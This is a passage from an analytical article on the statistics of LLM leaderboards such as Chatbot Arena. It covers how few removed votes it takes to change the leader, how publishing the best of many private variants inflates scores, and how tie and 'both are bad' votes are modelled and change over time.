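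The tests covered Chatbot Arena, its specialised leaderboards for images, web development and search, and MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions whose answers were judged by experts. For comparison, they also included rankings of basketball teams and tennis players made with the same kind of statistical model.

| Data | Votes or matches | Number removed to change first place | Share removed |
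|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In Chatbot Arena, two votes decided the order of two preview versions of GPT-4. In each, the voter preferred a much weaker model to GPT-4, Vicuna-13B in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. One voter had asked how to package Python classes, and the other had asked for C++ projects that a student could put on a CV. The researchers gave both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which favoured the GPT-4 answer each time.

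Removing votes at random had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials, and in 97 when they deleted 0.1%. On every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials with 1% deleted. Readers therefore needn't worry that losing a few votes at random would change the ranking. The study found that the lead was tiny, which a confidence interval would also have shown.

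Rankings that allowed for the intervals were still fragile. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with Arena's old ranking rule, which let several models share first place. In Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes was enough to change which models shared it. Some model is usually close to the cutoff for the leading group, and a few votes can move it in or out.

The percentages in the table need careful reading, because even a firm lead depends on a small share of the votes when the sample is large. In a direct contest with n decisive votes, a model that just passes the 95% test has 1.96 × √n more wins than losses, and removing that many of its wins would erase its lead. That is 54 wins (7% of the votes) with 750 votes, 334 (1.2%) with 29,000, and 1,960 (0.2%) with a million.

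On a leaderboard with hundreds of models, most votes don't involve either of the top two. If Carbon's opponents in mid-November were about as strong as it was, removing roughly 50 of its wins would have erased its 4-point lead over Argon. Those wins are more than 1% of Carbon's own votes but only about 0.0005% of the nine million on the leaderboard. It is therefore more informative to compare the number of votes removed with the number the two models have than with the leaderboard's total.

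How sturdy a ranking is probably depends most on how close the top competitors are. MT-bench compared only six models, led by GPT-4 and Claude-v1, which were 30 points apart on Chatbot Arena in late May 2023. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was sturdier because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. But the NBA ranking was almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, even though basketball games have objective winners and no careless voters. The tennis ranking was nearly as sturdy as MT-bench's.

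Another of the paper's experiments supports this. After the researchers removed every Chatbot Arena battle involving the second-placed model, they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader instead of 2. With the second to fifth models removed, they had to delete 63, which was still only 0.1% of the votes. Better questions and judges may help in a different way, by making real differences between models easier to see.

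Careless or dishonest votes can also affect a close ranking. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Other researchers have found that a few hundred dishonest votes could change the top ranks.

### Private tests and the best of many variants

The calculations so far assume that a company tests one model and publishes its score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many variants under anonymous names and could choose which to release. The study combined several sources covering two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

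"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted private model variants in battles sampled between January and March 2025. It found 27 from Meta, just before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 with the leaderboard for images included. By LMArena's own count, the site had run more than 300 pre-release tests by about April 2025, compared with just over 400 public models.

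Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some luck, and the highest one probably had good luck. If N equal variants have independent errors with standard deviation σ, then

expected best score = true score + c × σ,

where c depends only on N. It is 0 for one variant, 0.56 for two and 1.54 for ten. For a model with 3,000 votes against equal opponents, σ is about 6.3 points.

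| Equal variants tested | c | Inflation with 3,000 votes each | Inflation with 12,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 7 points |

The confidence interval doesn't account for choosing the best-scoring variant. It is calculated as if that variant were the only one, so a lucky score shifts the whole interval up.

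Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem by entering two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. Arena is right, since the difference is about 17±30 points, but its reply doesn't answer the objection, because a company that is free to publish only the higher score benefits from the noise. The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

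The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in their simulations, although their paper's summary gives about 100 points from ten. Arena objected that the spread of scores in those simulations was chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points that the formula gives.

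Much of the disagreement is about whether the variants really differ. For 20 variants to produce a 50-point gain, their measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times what luck produces with 3,000 votes. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. The company would then have found a variant that is better, at least for Arena's voters, and only about 3 of the 50 points would be luck. Arena similarly argues that helping companies find their best models is good. This seems right as far as the score is concerned, though a variant chosen to please Arena's visitors may not suit other users as well.

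Arena's estimate is therefore more plausible if we consider only luck. An error of 11 points is still serious at the top of the table, because it is almost three times Carbon's lead over Argon.

Arena also says that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive, but it shrinks slowly if votes from before the release still count. If a company picks the best of 50 equal variants after 3,000 votes each, another 2,000 votes after release would reduce the 14-point inflation only to about 9 points, and reducing it to about 1 would take 27,000. In its reply, Arena promised to mark a company's scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A cautious reader would wait longer than that before trusting a narrow lead. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private variants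 at a time.

Arena disputes that the policy was secret or unfair. It says it published its rules in March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

Singh and colleagues also found that some models received far more battles than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the day's battles, while the highest share for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. A lead therefore becomes firm much sooner when it involves a heavily sampled model. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

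Arena's and the paper's figures for open models' share of the leaderboard are closer than they first appear. Arena complained that the paper reported a share of only 8.8%, and said the true share was 40.9%. The paper's figure is 8.9%, and it covers only fully open-source models. The paper lists another 29.7% for models whose weights are public but whose training data or code may not be, which brings the total to 38.6%.

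Extra battles also give a company more examples of what Arena's visitors ask. To test how much this might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different mixtures of data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. It scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice test MMLU, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%, so the gain seems specific to Arena's kind of prompt. Arena pointed out that an AI model, rather than human voters, judged the ArenaHard answers. The experiment shows that such data can help on similar prompts, but it didn't measure how many points the data would add on the leaderboard.

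Another complaint concerns models that Arena stops showing. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's results on older prompts still affect the scores of the models it played. In a simulation, the researchers gave four models different strengths on two kinds of task and gradually shifted the battles from one kind to the other. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order of the four. The example is deliberately extreme, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. Differences between today's leading models are probably much smaller, but their leads are also smaller, so a smaller distortion could overturn them. Arena promised to mark retired models more clearly.

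## How tie votes are counted and how they shrink the gaps

On Arena's main leaderboard, a battle without a winner counts as half a win for each model. This pulls every pair of models towards an even result and narrows the gaps between their scores. In the votes up to 15 November 2026, first and tenth place were 29 points apart, or 36 points when Arena leaves these battles out. The larger leads are no more certain, however, because the margins of error grow by about the same proportion.

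### Half a win for each model

The Bradley-Terry model allows only a win for one side or the other, not a tie. The usual solution, borrowed from chess, is to count a tie as half a win for each model. Suppose that in 100 battles between models A and B, A wins 40, B wins 30, and 30 are ties. With half-wins, A scores 40 + 15 = 55 out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. If we ignore the ties, A has won 40 battles out of 70, or 57.1%, and its lead is 50 points.

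In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) describe half-wins as a common heuristic but think it more natural to use a model that includes ties as a possible outcome. Arena has kept to the simpler approach. When LMArena released its ranking code, the package contained the Bradley-Terry model and an extension for features such as style, but no separate model of ties.

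The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let p be the stronger model's chance of winning a battle that has a winner, and let t be the share of battles that have none. If t is the same however strong the two models are, then

expected score = t/2 + (1 − t)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

expected score − 1/2 = (1 − t)(p − 1/2).

The stronger model's advantage over an even result is therefore multiplied by 1 − t. For two models of similar strength, the gap in points is almost proportional to that advantage, so it shrinks by about the same factor. In the example, t is 0.3, so a 50-point gap shrinks to about 0.7 × 50 = 35 points.

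A change in voters' habits could therefore narrow the gaps on a leaderboard even if the models stayed the same. If the share of battles without a winner rose from 25% to 35% and the decisive votes split as before, a 40-point gap would fall to about 35 points.

In a direct contest, ties shrink a large gap to less than 1 − t times its original size. If a third of battles had no winner, a model that won all the others would score 83%, so its lead could not exceed 280 points however good it was. This limit matters less in practice, for two reasons. Voters probably call fewer ties when one answer is much better, and the leaderboard mostly estimates a large gap by adding up the smaller gaps between intermediate models, rather than from direct contests. Each of those smaller gaps shrinks to about 1 − t times its size.

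### The same votes with and without ties

Arena publishes a version of the text leaderboard that excludes ties, so we can check the formula against real votes. The next table compares that version with the main leaderboard, both for votes up to 15 November 2026. The last row is a Llama 3 model from Meta, which had 156,876 votes and ranked 310th in both versions.

| Gap from first place to | With ties | Without ties | Ratio |
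|---|---|---|---|
| 10th place | 29 | 36 | 0.81 |
| 50th place | 55 | 71 | 0.77 |
| 100th place | 87 | 113 | 0.77 |
| 200th place | 152 | 205 | 0.74 |
| 300th place | 238 | 337 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 (310th) | 249 | 356 | 0.70 |

The vote counts show that the ten highest-scoring models each lost between 23% and 26% of their votes when Arena dropped battles, so the formula predicts a ratio of about 0.75 for them. The measured ratio is 0.81, but because Arena rounds its scores to whole points, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.86. The formula slightly overstates the shrinkage here.

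Further down, the ratio falls because the older models there had more battles without a winner. Between 200th and 300th place, the gap is 86 points with ties counted and 132 without them, a ratio of 0.65. Most of the heavily sampled models in that range lost about a third of their votes when ties were removed, so the formula works well here too. For Llama 3, which lost 34%, a direct contest with the leader would give a ratio of 0.55 if ties were equally common in every pairing. The measured ratio of 0.70 is much closer to the 0.66 that a chain of small gaps would give.

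Arena's scores with and without ties are on different scales, so they can't be compared with each other. When Arena drops the ties, Gemini 4 Carbon rises from 1,526 points to 1,550, while Llama 3 falls from 1,277 to 1,194.

#### Whether "exclude ties" also drops "both are bad"

Arena almost certainly drops "both are bad" votes as well as tie votes. Judging by the sample of older votes described earlier, a model from that period should lose about 19% of its votes if Arena dropped only the tie votes, and about 36% if it dropped both kinds. Llama 3 lost 34%, which is close to the second figure.

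Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had 194,909 votes with ties and 133,332 without, a drop of 32%. In a separate analysis of votes from 2024, only 21% of its battles were ties. The difference is about what one would expect if Arena also removed the "both are bad" votes, so the figures above for battles without a winner combine those votes with ties.

#### Why the margins grow too

Dropping ties widens the margin of error from ±10 to ±13 for Carbon, from ±5 to ±7 for Gemini 4 Argon, and from ±4 to ±6 for Llama 3. This is partly because fewer votes remain, but that alone would widen Carbon's margin only to about ±11.

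The rest comes from the change of scale. When two models are nearly equal, each has an expected score of about one half. A tie gives each exactly one half, so it adds almost no random variation. Leaving ties out removes these results and keeps all the variation from the decisive votes. The estimated gap and its margin of error both grow by a factor of 1/(1 − t).

In the 100 battles between A and B, counting ties as half-wins gives A a lead of 35±57 points, and leaving them out gives 50±82. The lead is 0.61 times its margin of error in both cases. The larger lead doesn't make it any clearer which model is better, because both leads rest on the same 40 votes for A and 30 for B.

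The same happens with real models. Muse Wonder leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 10±7 points with ties and by 14±9 without them. Carbon's lead over Argon shrinks from 4±11 to 3±15, but a one-point change could easily come from rounding, and the two remain statistically tied.

#### What happens to the order

The top eight models keep the same order. An Anthropic model rises from eleventh to ninth, which moves Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 down one place each. Carbon and Argon keep their rank spreads of 1–3, and Muse Wonder's changes only from 1–8 to 1–7.

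Larger moves occur where many models have almost the same score. When ties are left out, a Google model climbs from 46th place to 36th, while a model from the Chinese company Z.ai falls from 36th to 45th. The two models have almost the same score either way, with the Z.ai model 2 points ahead when ties are counted and 1 point behind when they are not.

The order could change more if the leading models had very different shares of ties. Suppose that against the same opponent, one model wins 40 battles, loses 30 and ties 30, while another wins 50, loses 40 and ties 10. If each tie counts as half a win, both models are 35 points ahead of the opponent. If ties are dropped, the first leads by 50 points and the second by 39. The top ten models in November had similar shares of battles without a winner, so the choice of method had little effect on their order.

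Half-wins also explain little of the narrowing in scores since 2023. Without them, the top ten models in November 2026 still span only 36 points, and the 284-point gap from May 2023 would also have been larger. Half-wins could account for a tenfold narrowing only if tie votes had become far more common, and the scores calculated without ties show that they have not.

### Models that give ties their own probability

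The two best-known extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow for ties are the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, and the Davidson model, from 1970. Each predicts the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie in a battle, and each has a parameter that controls how common ties are.

#### Rao-Kupper: a difference too small to notice

In the Rao-Kupper model, a voter picks a winner only if one answer seems better by more than a certain threshold, and otherwise calls a tie. The perceived difference varies from battle to battle because models do better on some questions than others and voters have different tastes.

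On the Arena scale, let d be A's lead in points and h the threshold. Then

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d − h)/400))

chance that B wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((d + h)/400))

and the chance of a tie is whatever remains. With a threshold of zero there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Take the same 100 battles, in which A won 40%, B won 30% and 30% were ties. A's share of wins gives

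d − h = 400 × log₁₀(40/60) = −70,

and B's share gives

−d − h = 400 × log₁₀(30/70) = −147.

The two equations give a lead of about 38 points for A and a threshold of about 109 points. The threshold is much larger than most gaps at the top of the leaderboard because the perceived difference between two models varies far more from battle to battle than the models' average strengths differ.

The threshold also explains why a voter may see no difference between A and B, and none between B and C, but still prefer A to C. Two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Huang, Sun and Yang, who mainly study AI judges, treat patterns like this as inconsistencies and filter out questions that produce too many inconsistent results. But a careful voter would produce some of these patterns, so removing them could discard good evidence.

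#### Davidson: ties most likely between equals

The Davidson model has no threshold. It makes the chance of a tie depend on the geometric mean of the two models' chances of winning, so ties are most common between equals and become rarer as one model pulls ahead. If ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the strengths of A and B, and ν sets how common ties are, then

chance that A wins = e^ξ₁ / D

chance that B wins = e^ξ₂ / D

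chance of a tie = ν√(e^ξ₁ × e^ξ₂) / D

where D is the sum of the three numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting ν to zero again gives the Bradley-Terry model.

Dividing the first line by the second removes both D and ν, so A's lead depends only on the ratio of its wins to B's. That lead is 400 × log₁₀(40/30), or 50 points. The value of ν is 30/√(40 × 30), about 0.87, at which 30% of battles between two equal models would end in a tie.

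| Treatment of the 30 ties | A's lead | What the lead describes |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 35 | A's average score per battle |
| Left out | 50 | A's chance of winning a decisive vote |
| Rao-Kupper | 38 | A's average advantage, with a threshold of 109 points |
| Davidson | 50 | The ratio of A's wins to B's, with ν = 0.87 |

All four leads come from the same votes, but they span 15 points, more than three times Carbon's lead over Argon. The treatments define a point differently, so their leads aren't comparable.

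The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models do make different predictions about unequal pairs. With the parameters from this example, if a stronger model wins ten times as often as a weaker one, the Davidson model predicts that 20% of their battles will be ties, and the Rao-Kupper model predicts 15%. Anyone with enough votes between strong and weak models could test which prediction is more accurate.

The Davidson model also gives half-wins a justification, at least for ranking. Each AI model's strength enters the formula for a tie under a square root, so a tie affects the estimated strength half as much as a win does. Fitting the Davidson model requires only each AI model's wins plus half its ties against each opponent, together with how common ties are overall. If every pair of AI models met equally often and ν were the same for every pair, the Davidson model and half-wins would produce the same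 order.

### What an explicit tie model gains on Arena's votes

Siavash Ameli and colleagues tested these extensions on Chatbot Arena's votes in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). They used 1.37 million comparisons, of which 20.4% were ties, and tried 30 configurations based on the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models.

Ameli and colleagues thought that one tie parameter for the whole leaderboard might be too simple, since some chatbots may produce more ties than others of the same strength. They developed a factored tie model, which gives each chatbot its own tie parameters and combines those of the two chatbots in a battle. For 129 chatbots, the simplest version needs only 129 tie parameters. A separate parameter for each pair would require 8,256, and many of those pairs have few battles or none.

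Their software, *leaderbot*, is available on PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, and its page there gives results for nine configurations. The table below compares two versions of the Davidson model that differ only in how they handle ties. Lower numbers are better, and errors are comparable only within a column.

| Tie parameters | Total parameters | Cross-entropy | Error on ties | Error on ties in new votes |
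|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all chatbots | 259 | 1.0098 | 49.3 | 33.0 |
| One per chatbot | 387 | 1.0075 | 35.7 | 31.6 |

Cross-entropy measures how surprising the votes are under a model's predictions. It falls by only 0.0023 per vote, but this adds up to about 3,000 units over 1.37 million votes. Adding 128 useless parameters would improve the total by only about 64 units by chance. The improvement is therefore real, and chatbots seem to differ in how often they tie, even after allowing for their strength.

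It is less clear how much the factored version improves predictions. It reduced the average error on ties by 28% on the votes used to fit the models. When Ameli and colleagues fitted the models to part of the votes and tested them on the rest, the error on ties fell by only 4%, and the error across wins, losses and ties together fell by 2%. Much of the apparent gain came from more closely matching the particular votes used to fit the models.

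The largest Rao-Kupper model listed, with 516 parameters, had an average error on new votes about 17% higher than that of a version with half as many, so a more detailed model can be worse at predicting new votes. The factored ties may not have caused the higher error, because the largest model also let the chatbots' performances be correlated.

The plain Bradley-Terry model has a cross-entropy of only 0.6553 on the same page, which looks much better than these scores but isn't a fair comparison because it leaves out the model's failure on ties. The model assigns ties zero probability, so counting even one would make its cross-entropy infinite.

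A better fit also does not necessarily change the ranking. The factored version of the Davidson model still has to match each chatbot's wins plus half its ties, unless it includes the optional correlations between chatbots. The extra parameters mainly affect chatbots that tie unusually often or rarely. A strong chatbot with many ties would move up a little, because the factored model attributes some of those ties to the chatbot's tendency to tie instead of treating them all as evidence that its opponents are close in strength. The comparison with and without ties showed that the top chatbots' tie rates are too similar for this effect to be large.

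Ameli and colleagues appear to leave "both are bad" votes out of their tie counts. PyPI lists ties at 20% to 25% for each of their top 20 chatbots, with wins and losses making up the rest. If they had counted "both are bad" votes as ties, the share would be closer to the 36% in the sample of older votes. Without "both are bad" votes, ties make up 22.6% of that sample, close to their overall figure of 20.4%. Their results therefore cover only ordinary tie votes, while Arena's comparison with and without ties covers both kinds.

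### Choosing a treatment

Counting a tie as half a win for each model is good enough for deciding which of two leading models is ahead. This method uses every vote and has some support from the Davidson model, and leaving out ties would rarely change the answer. But the resulting score no longer measures how often people prefer one model. Two models that tie in every battle get the same result as two that each win half of their battles, although in the second case the choice matters to every voter.

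Leaving out ties gives a win rate with a simpler meaning, the chance that a model wins when the voter has a preference. This is the better figure for readers who want to know which model people choose when they don't call a tie. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggested that Arena should perhaps leave out ties by default. *Model Rankings*, a leaderboard at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), already does so in its head-to-head win rates.

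But leaving out ties can make a difference look more important than it is. In the earlier example of 100,000 battles with 60,000 ties, counting ties as half-wins gave the first model a lead of 7 points, and leaving them out gives it a lead of 17, though only 2 more voters in every 100 chose the first model than the second. Excluding ties may also change the mix of questions. If voters mostly call ties on easy questions, the remaining battles will involve harder questions than a typical user asks.

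An explicit tie model predicts wins, losses and ties separately, so there is no need to choose between these two figures. It is the right tool for someone who has access to the votes and wants to know how often users would notice a difference. However, it requires an assumption about how ties arise, and that assumption can affect the scale, as the lead is 38 points under the Rao-Kupper model and 50 under the Davidson model. It is also harder to fit and explain, which probably matters more for a public leaderboard than a small improvement in prediction.

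None of these treatments makes full use of a "both are bad" vote. A Bradley-Terry score is purely relative, so two poor answers count the same as two excellent ones. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of individual Arena votes, a model gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for either a loss or a "both are bad" vote, so its average falls when both models fail. These scores are suitable for measuring how satisfied people are with each model, but they can't be used directly in a Bradley-Terry fit, where the two models' results must add up to 1.

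For most buyers, the most useful figures are the shares of wins, losses and ties. In November, for example, the gap between first and tenth place on the main leaderboard was 29 points. If 24% of battles between those two models had no winner, the leader would win about 422 of 1,000 battles and lose about 338, and voters would pick neither model in the other 240. A buyer can see from this that the leader is ahead, but that in more than half of the battles voters wouldn't prefer its answer.

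Anyone who sets a minimum gap that matters has to say which scale it is on. Because about 24% of battles have no winner, 10 points on the main leaderboard correspond to about 13 points on the version without ties. A reader who applied a 10-point minimum to both would count smaller differences as important on the version without ties.

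## What a tie vote means and whether such votes are rising

A tie vote is weak evidence that two models are equally good. Voters call more ties when the question is very easy or the two answers are worded alike. The gap in the models' overall strength has much effect only when it is large. There is no good evidence that tie votes are becoming more common. On models that never changed, the share of tie votes stayed roughly level from May 2023 to August 2024, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose steeply. Battles without a winner are now rarer among the leading models than among the models of 2024, but it isn't clear how much of that difference comes from tie votes.

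### Whether ties mean equal ability

In chess, a draw is a sign that two players are about equally strong, so a rating system moves their ratings closer together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether this makes sense for AI models. They used three sets of battles from Arena: 106,000 between 55 text models, 24,000 between 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 between 17 models that answer questions about images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles in each set were draws.

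Tang and colleagues almost certainly count both tie votes and "both are bad" votes as draws, because their only outcomes are wins, losses and draws. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted the two separately in Arena's log of 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Together, they made up about 36% of the votes, similar to Tang and colleagues' share of draws.

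#### Predicting battles without the draws

Tang and colleagues went through the battles in the order they happened. A rating system predicted a win, a loss or a draw from the current ratings, then updated the ratings after each battle. The researchers then repeated the run without updating the ratings after draws, though the system still predicted them. If draws are good evidence about strength, skipping these updates should make the predictions worse.

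Prediction accuracy improved slightly. Averaged over the three sets, the relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after every vote, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill, a system designed to match players on Xbox Live. On the search battles, for example, Elo went from 43.9% correct to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come just from using fewer battles.

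But the gain may come partly from how these systems update ratings. Elo adjusts ratings by a similar amount after each battle, however many came before, so they keep fluctuating around their true values. If 35% of battles are draws, ignoring them widens the gaps between models by a factor of about 1.5, but increases the fluctuations by a factor of only about 1.2 (the square root of 1.5). The ratings then reflect the true order more reliably, even if draws are as informative as they are in chess. This would explain why Elo gained the most, while Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, which make smaller adjustments as a rating becomes more certain, gained the least.

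Arena's leaderboard doesn't have this problem, because it fits all the votes at once. Leaving ties out of that fit widens the score gaps and the margins of error by about the same factor. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think Arena's ranking would be more accurate without ties.

#### Easy questions and questions with one right answer

Tang and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the text battles and had GPT-4.1 rate each prompt from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of other battles are draws, the rates for these prompts would be about 48% and 47%, respectively. This is because voters have little to choose between when both models give the same answer, as they will when someone asks for the capital of France.

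Draws were about equally common at every difficulty from 1 to 5, so the effect doesn't increase steadily as prompts get easier. The only other clear difference by subjectivity was that voters called fewer draws on the most subjective prompts, perhaps because people have stronger preferences about creative writing.

The effect of easy prompts on tie votes alone is probably larger than 1.37, because that figure also includes "both are bad" votes, which are less common on easy prompts. In Chen and colleagues' data, "both are bad" votes made up 14.7% of votes on easy English prompts, compared with 17.2% on all English prompts. The extra draws on easy prompts are therefore probably tie votes.

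GPT-4.1's difficulty ratings may differ from a voter's, and 3,000 battles is a small sample to divide among six levels. The text battles also date from the summer of 2024. Many prompts that were difficult for models then are probably easy for today's, so the same prompts might produce more ties now.

#### How much closeness matters

Tang and colleagues also sorted all 106,000 text battles by the difference between the two models' ratings. Draws were about as common between models far apart as between close ones, except in the most unequal tenth of battles, where they were 4% to 11% less likely. The researchers concluded that draws have little to do with equal ability.

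That conclusion is too strong, because the Davidson model, in which ties are most common between equals, predicts almost the same pattern. If two equal AI models tie in 35% of their battles, it predicts ties in about 34% of battles between models 100 points apart and about 32% between models 200 points apart. These are relative drops of 3% and 10%, close to what Tang and colleagues found in the most unequal battles.

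When the gaps between models are larger, their size has a visible effect on how often the models tie. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked at pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median share of ties was 11.4% for all pairs and 21.1% for pairs where neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. Across all pairs, the correlation between the share of ties and the size of the winner's advantage was −0.575.

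Most of Lee's pairs were badly mismatched. In the median pair, the stronger model won about 82% of decisive votes, which corresponds to a lead of about 265 points. The two studies are therefore compatible, since ties are much more common between close models than between mismatched ones, but a small change in the gap barely changes how often they occur. Under the Davidson model, the 29-point gap between first and tenth place in mid-November 2026 would lower the share of ties by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so counting tie votes is almost useless for finding out which of the leading models are level.

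#### Models from the same family

Voters also call more ties between related models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used the same log as Chen and colleagues and sorted pairs of models by how closely they were related. Two versions of one model, such as GPT-4 releases from different months, tied in 44% of their battles. Two models of different sizes from the same generation tied in 43%, and unrelated models in 35%. The difference mostly remained when Bakshi and colleagues compared pairs with similar score gaps.

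These shares appear to include "both are bad" votes, so related models may tie more often because they fail on the same questions. But pairs whose answers used more similar wording also had more ties, with a correlation of about 0.4, so similar answers are probably one cause, regardless of the models' overall strength.

Two related models can tie often even when voters prefer one of them. When voters did pick a winner, they agreed with each other more than the scores implied. For example, the scores gave Yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating its sibling Yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. Overall, decisive votes between versions of one model were as one-sided as the Bradley-Terry model would predict for score gaps 37% larger than the actual ones. Siblings often give nearly the same answer, and when their answers do differ, the few differences may all favour the better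 model.

The 37% falls to 19% if ties count as half a win, as they do on Arena. A set of votes from April to July 2025 shows a similar pattern but is too small to confirm the effect for versions of one model. Even so, anyone comparing a company's new model with its old one should look at the direct battles between them as well as their scores.

### Harsher votes on models that did not change

If easy questions produce ties, ties might become more common as models improve, since more questions become easy. Comparing the share of tie votes in different years wouldn't be a fair test, because the models, voters and questions all changed. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by following the same pairs of models over time.

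They kept only models that should not have changed: 33 dated versions that companies had promised to keep fixed, and 73 models with published weights. They excluded 23 names, such as "claude-1", that could refer to different models at different times. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs from May 2023 to August 2024. For these votes they fitted an equation of the form

chance of "both are bad" = baseline for the pair + β × months since May 2023 + effects of the prompt,

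where β is the monthly change. Each pair has its own baseline, which absorbs how good the two models are. Only changes in the votes on the same pair can affect β, so it doesn't matter that stronger models joined the site and weaker ones left. The researchers then fitted the same equation for tie votes, decisive votes and the stronger model's share of decisive votes.

| | Average | Change per month, May 2023 to August 2024 | Change per month, 2024 only |
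|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" votes | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| Tie votes | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Decisive votes | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Voters became much more willing to reject both answers, and they picked a winner less often. A simpler check, limited to the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in each of two periods (May to October 2023 and February to August 2024), gives the same result. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

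The ranking of the models was more stable. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes didn't change, with a 95% interval for the change from January to August of −1.9 to 1.9 points. If voters had become careless, this share should have moved towards 50%. It fell during 2023, at one stage by more than 9 points, but few people were voting then, and they were comparing a small set of early models.

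#### Checking the prompts, the serving and the interface

Apart from the voters, harder questions are the most obvious thing that could have made the answers look worse. LMSYS had used a language model to tag every prompt for features such as complexity and problem solving. When Chen and colleagues controlled for these tags, the language, code, mathematics and the length of the prompt and conversation, the monthly rise only fell from 1.71 to 1.57 points. The rise was 1.30 points on easy English prompts with a single question and answer, and at least 1.5 in each of the seven most common languages.

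A company might also have changed how it ran a fixed version, for example by giving it new hidden instructions or a shorter limit on answers. This would often change the length of the answers, but among pairs whose answers kept a stable length, "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.16 points a month. The rise was 1.41 points for dated OpenAI and Anthropic models and 2.12 for models with published weights.

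The researchers checked whether interface changes explained the trend, using the 56 changes recorded in the public code history of Arena's battle page. They allowed the share of "both are bad" votes to jump at each change and measured only the trend in between. The share rose by 1.03 percentage points a month when they allowed a jump at every change, and by 2.61 when they allowed jumps only at the 11 largest changes. The jumps at those 11 changes were no bigger on average than the jumps at other dates.

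The check on prompts is the least convincing of the three. The log doesn't contain the prompts, so people could have asked harder questions that received the same tags. Chen and colleagues calculate that these hidden differences would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole trend. But this assumes that a complete description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes on a pair, compared with 2.0% for the measured features. If it explained 10%, the hidden differences would have to matter only 2.7 times as much. Hidden differences still seem unlikely to account for all of the rise, but they could account for some.

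#### Why the voters probably changed

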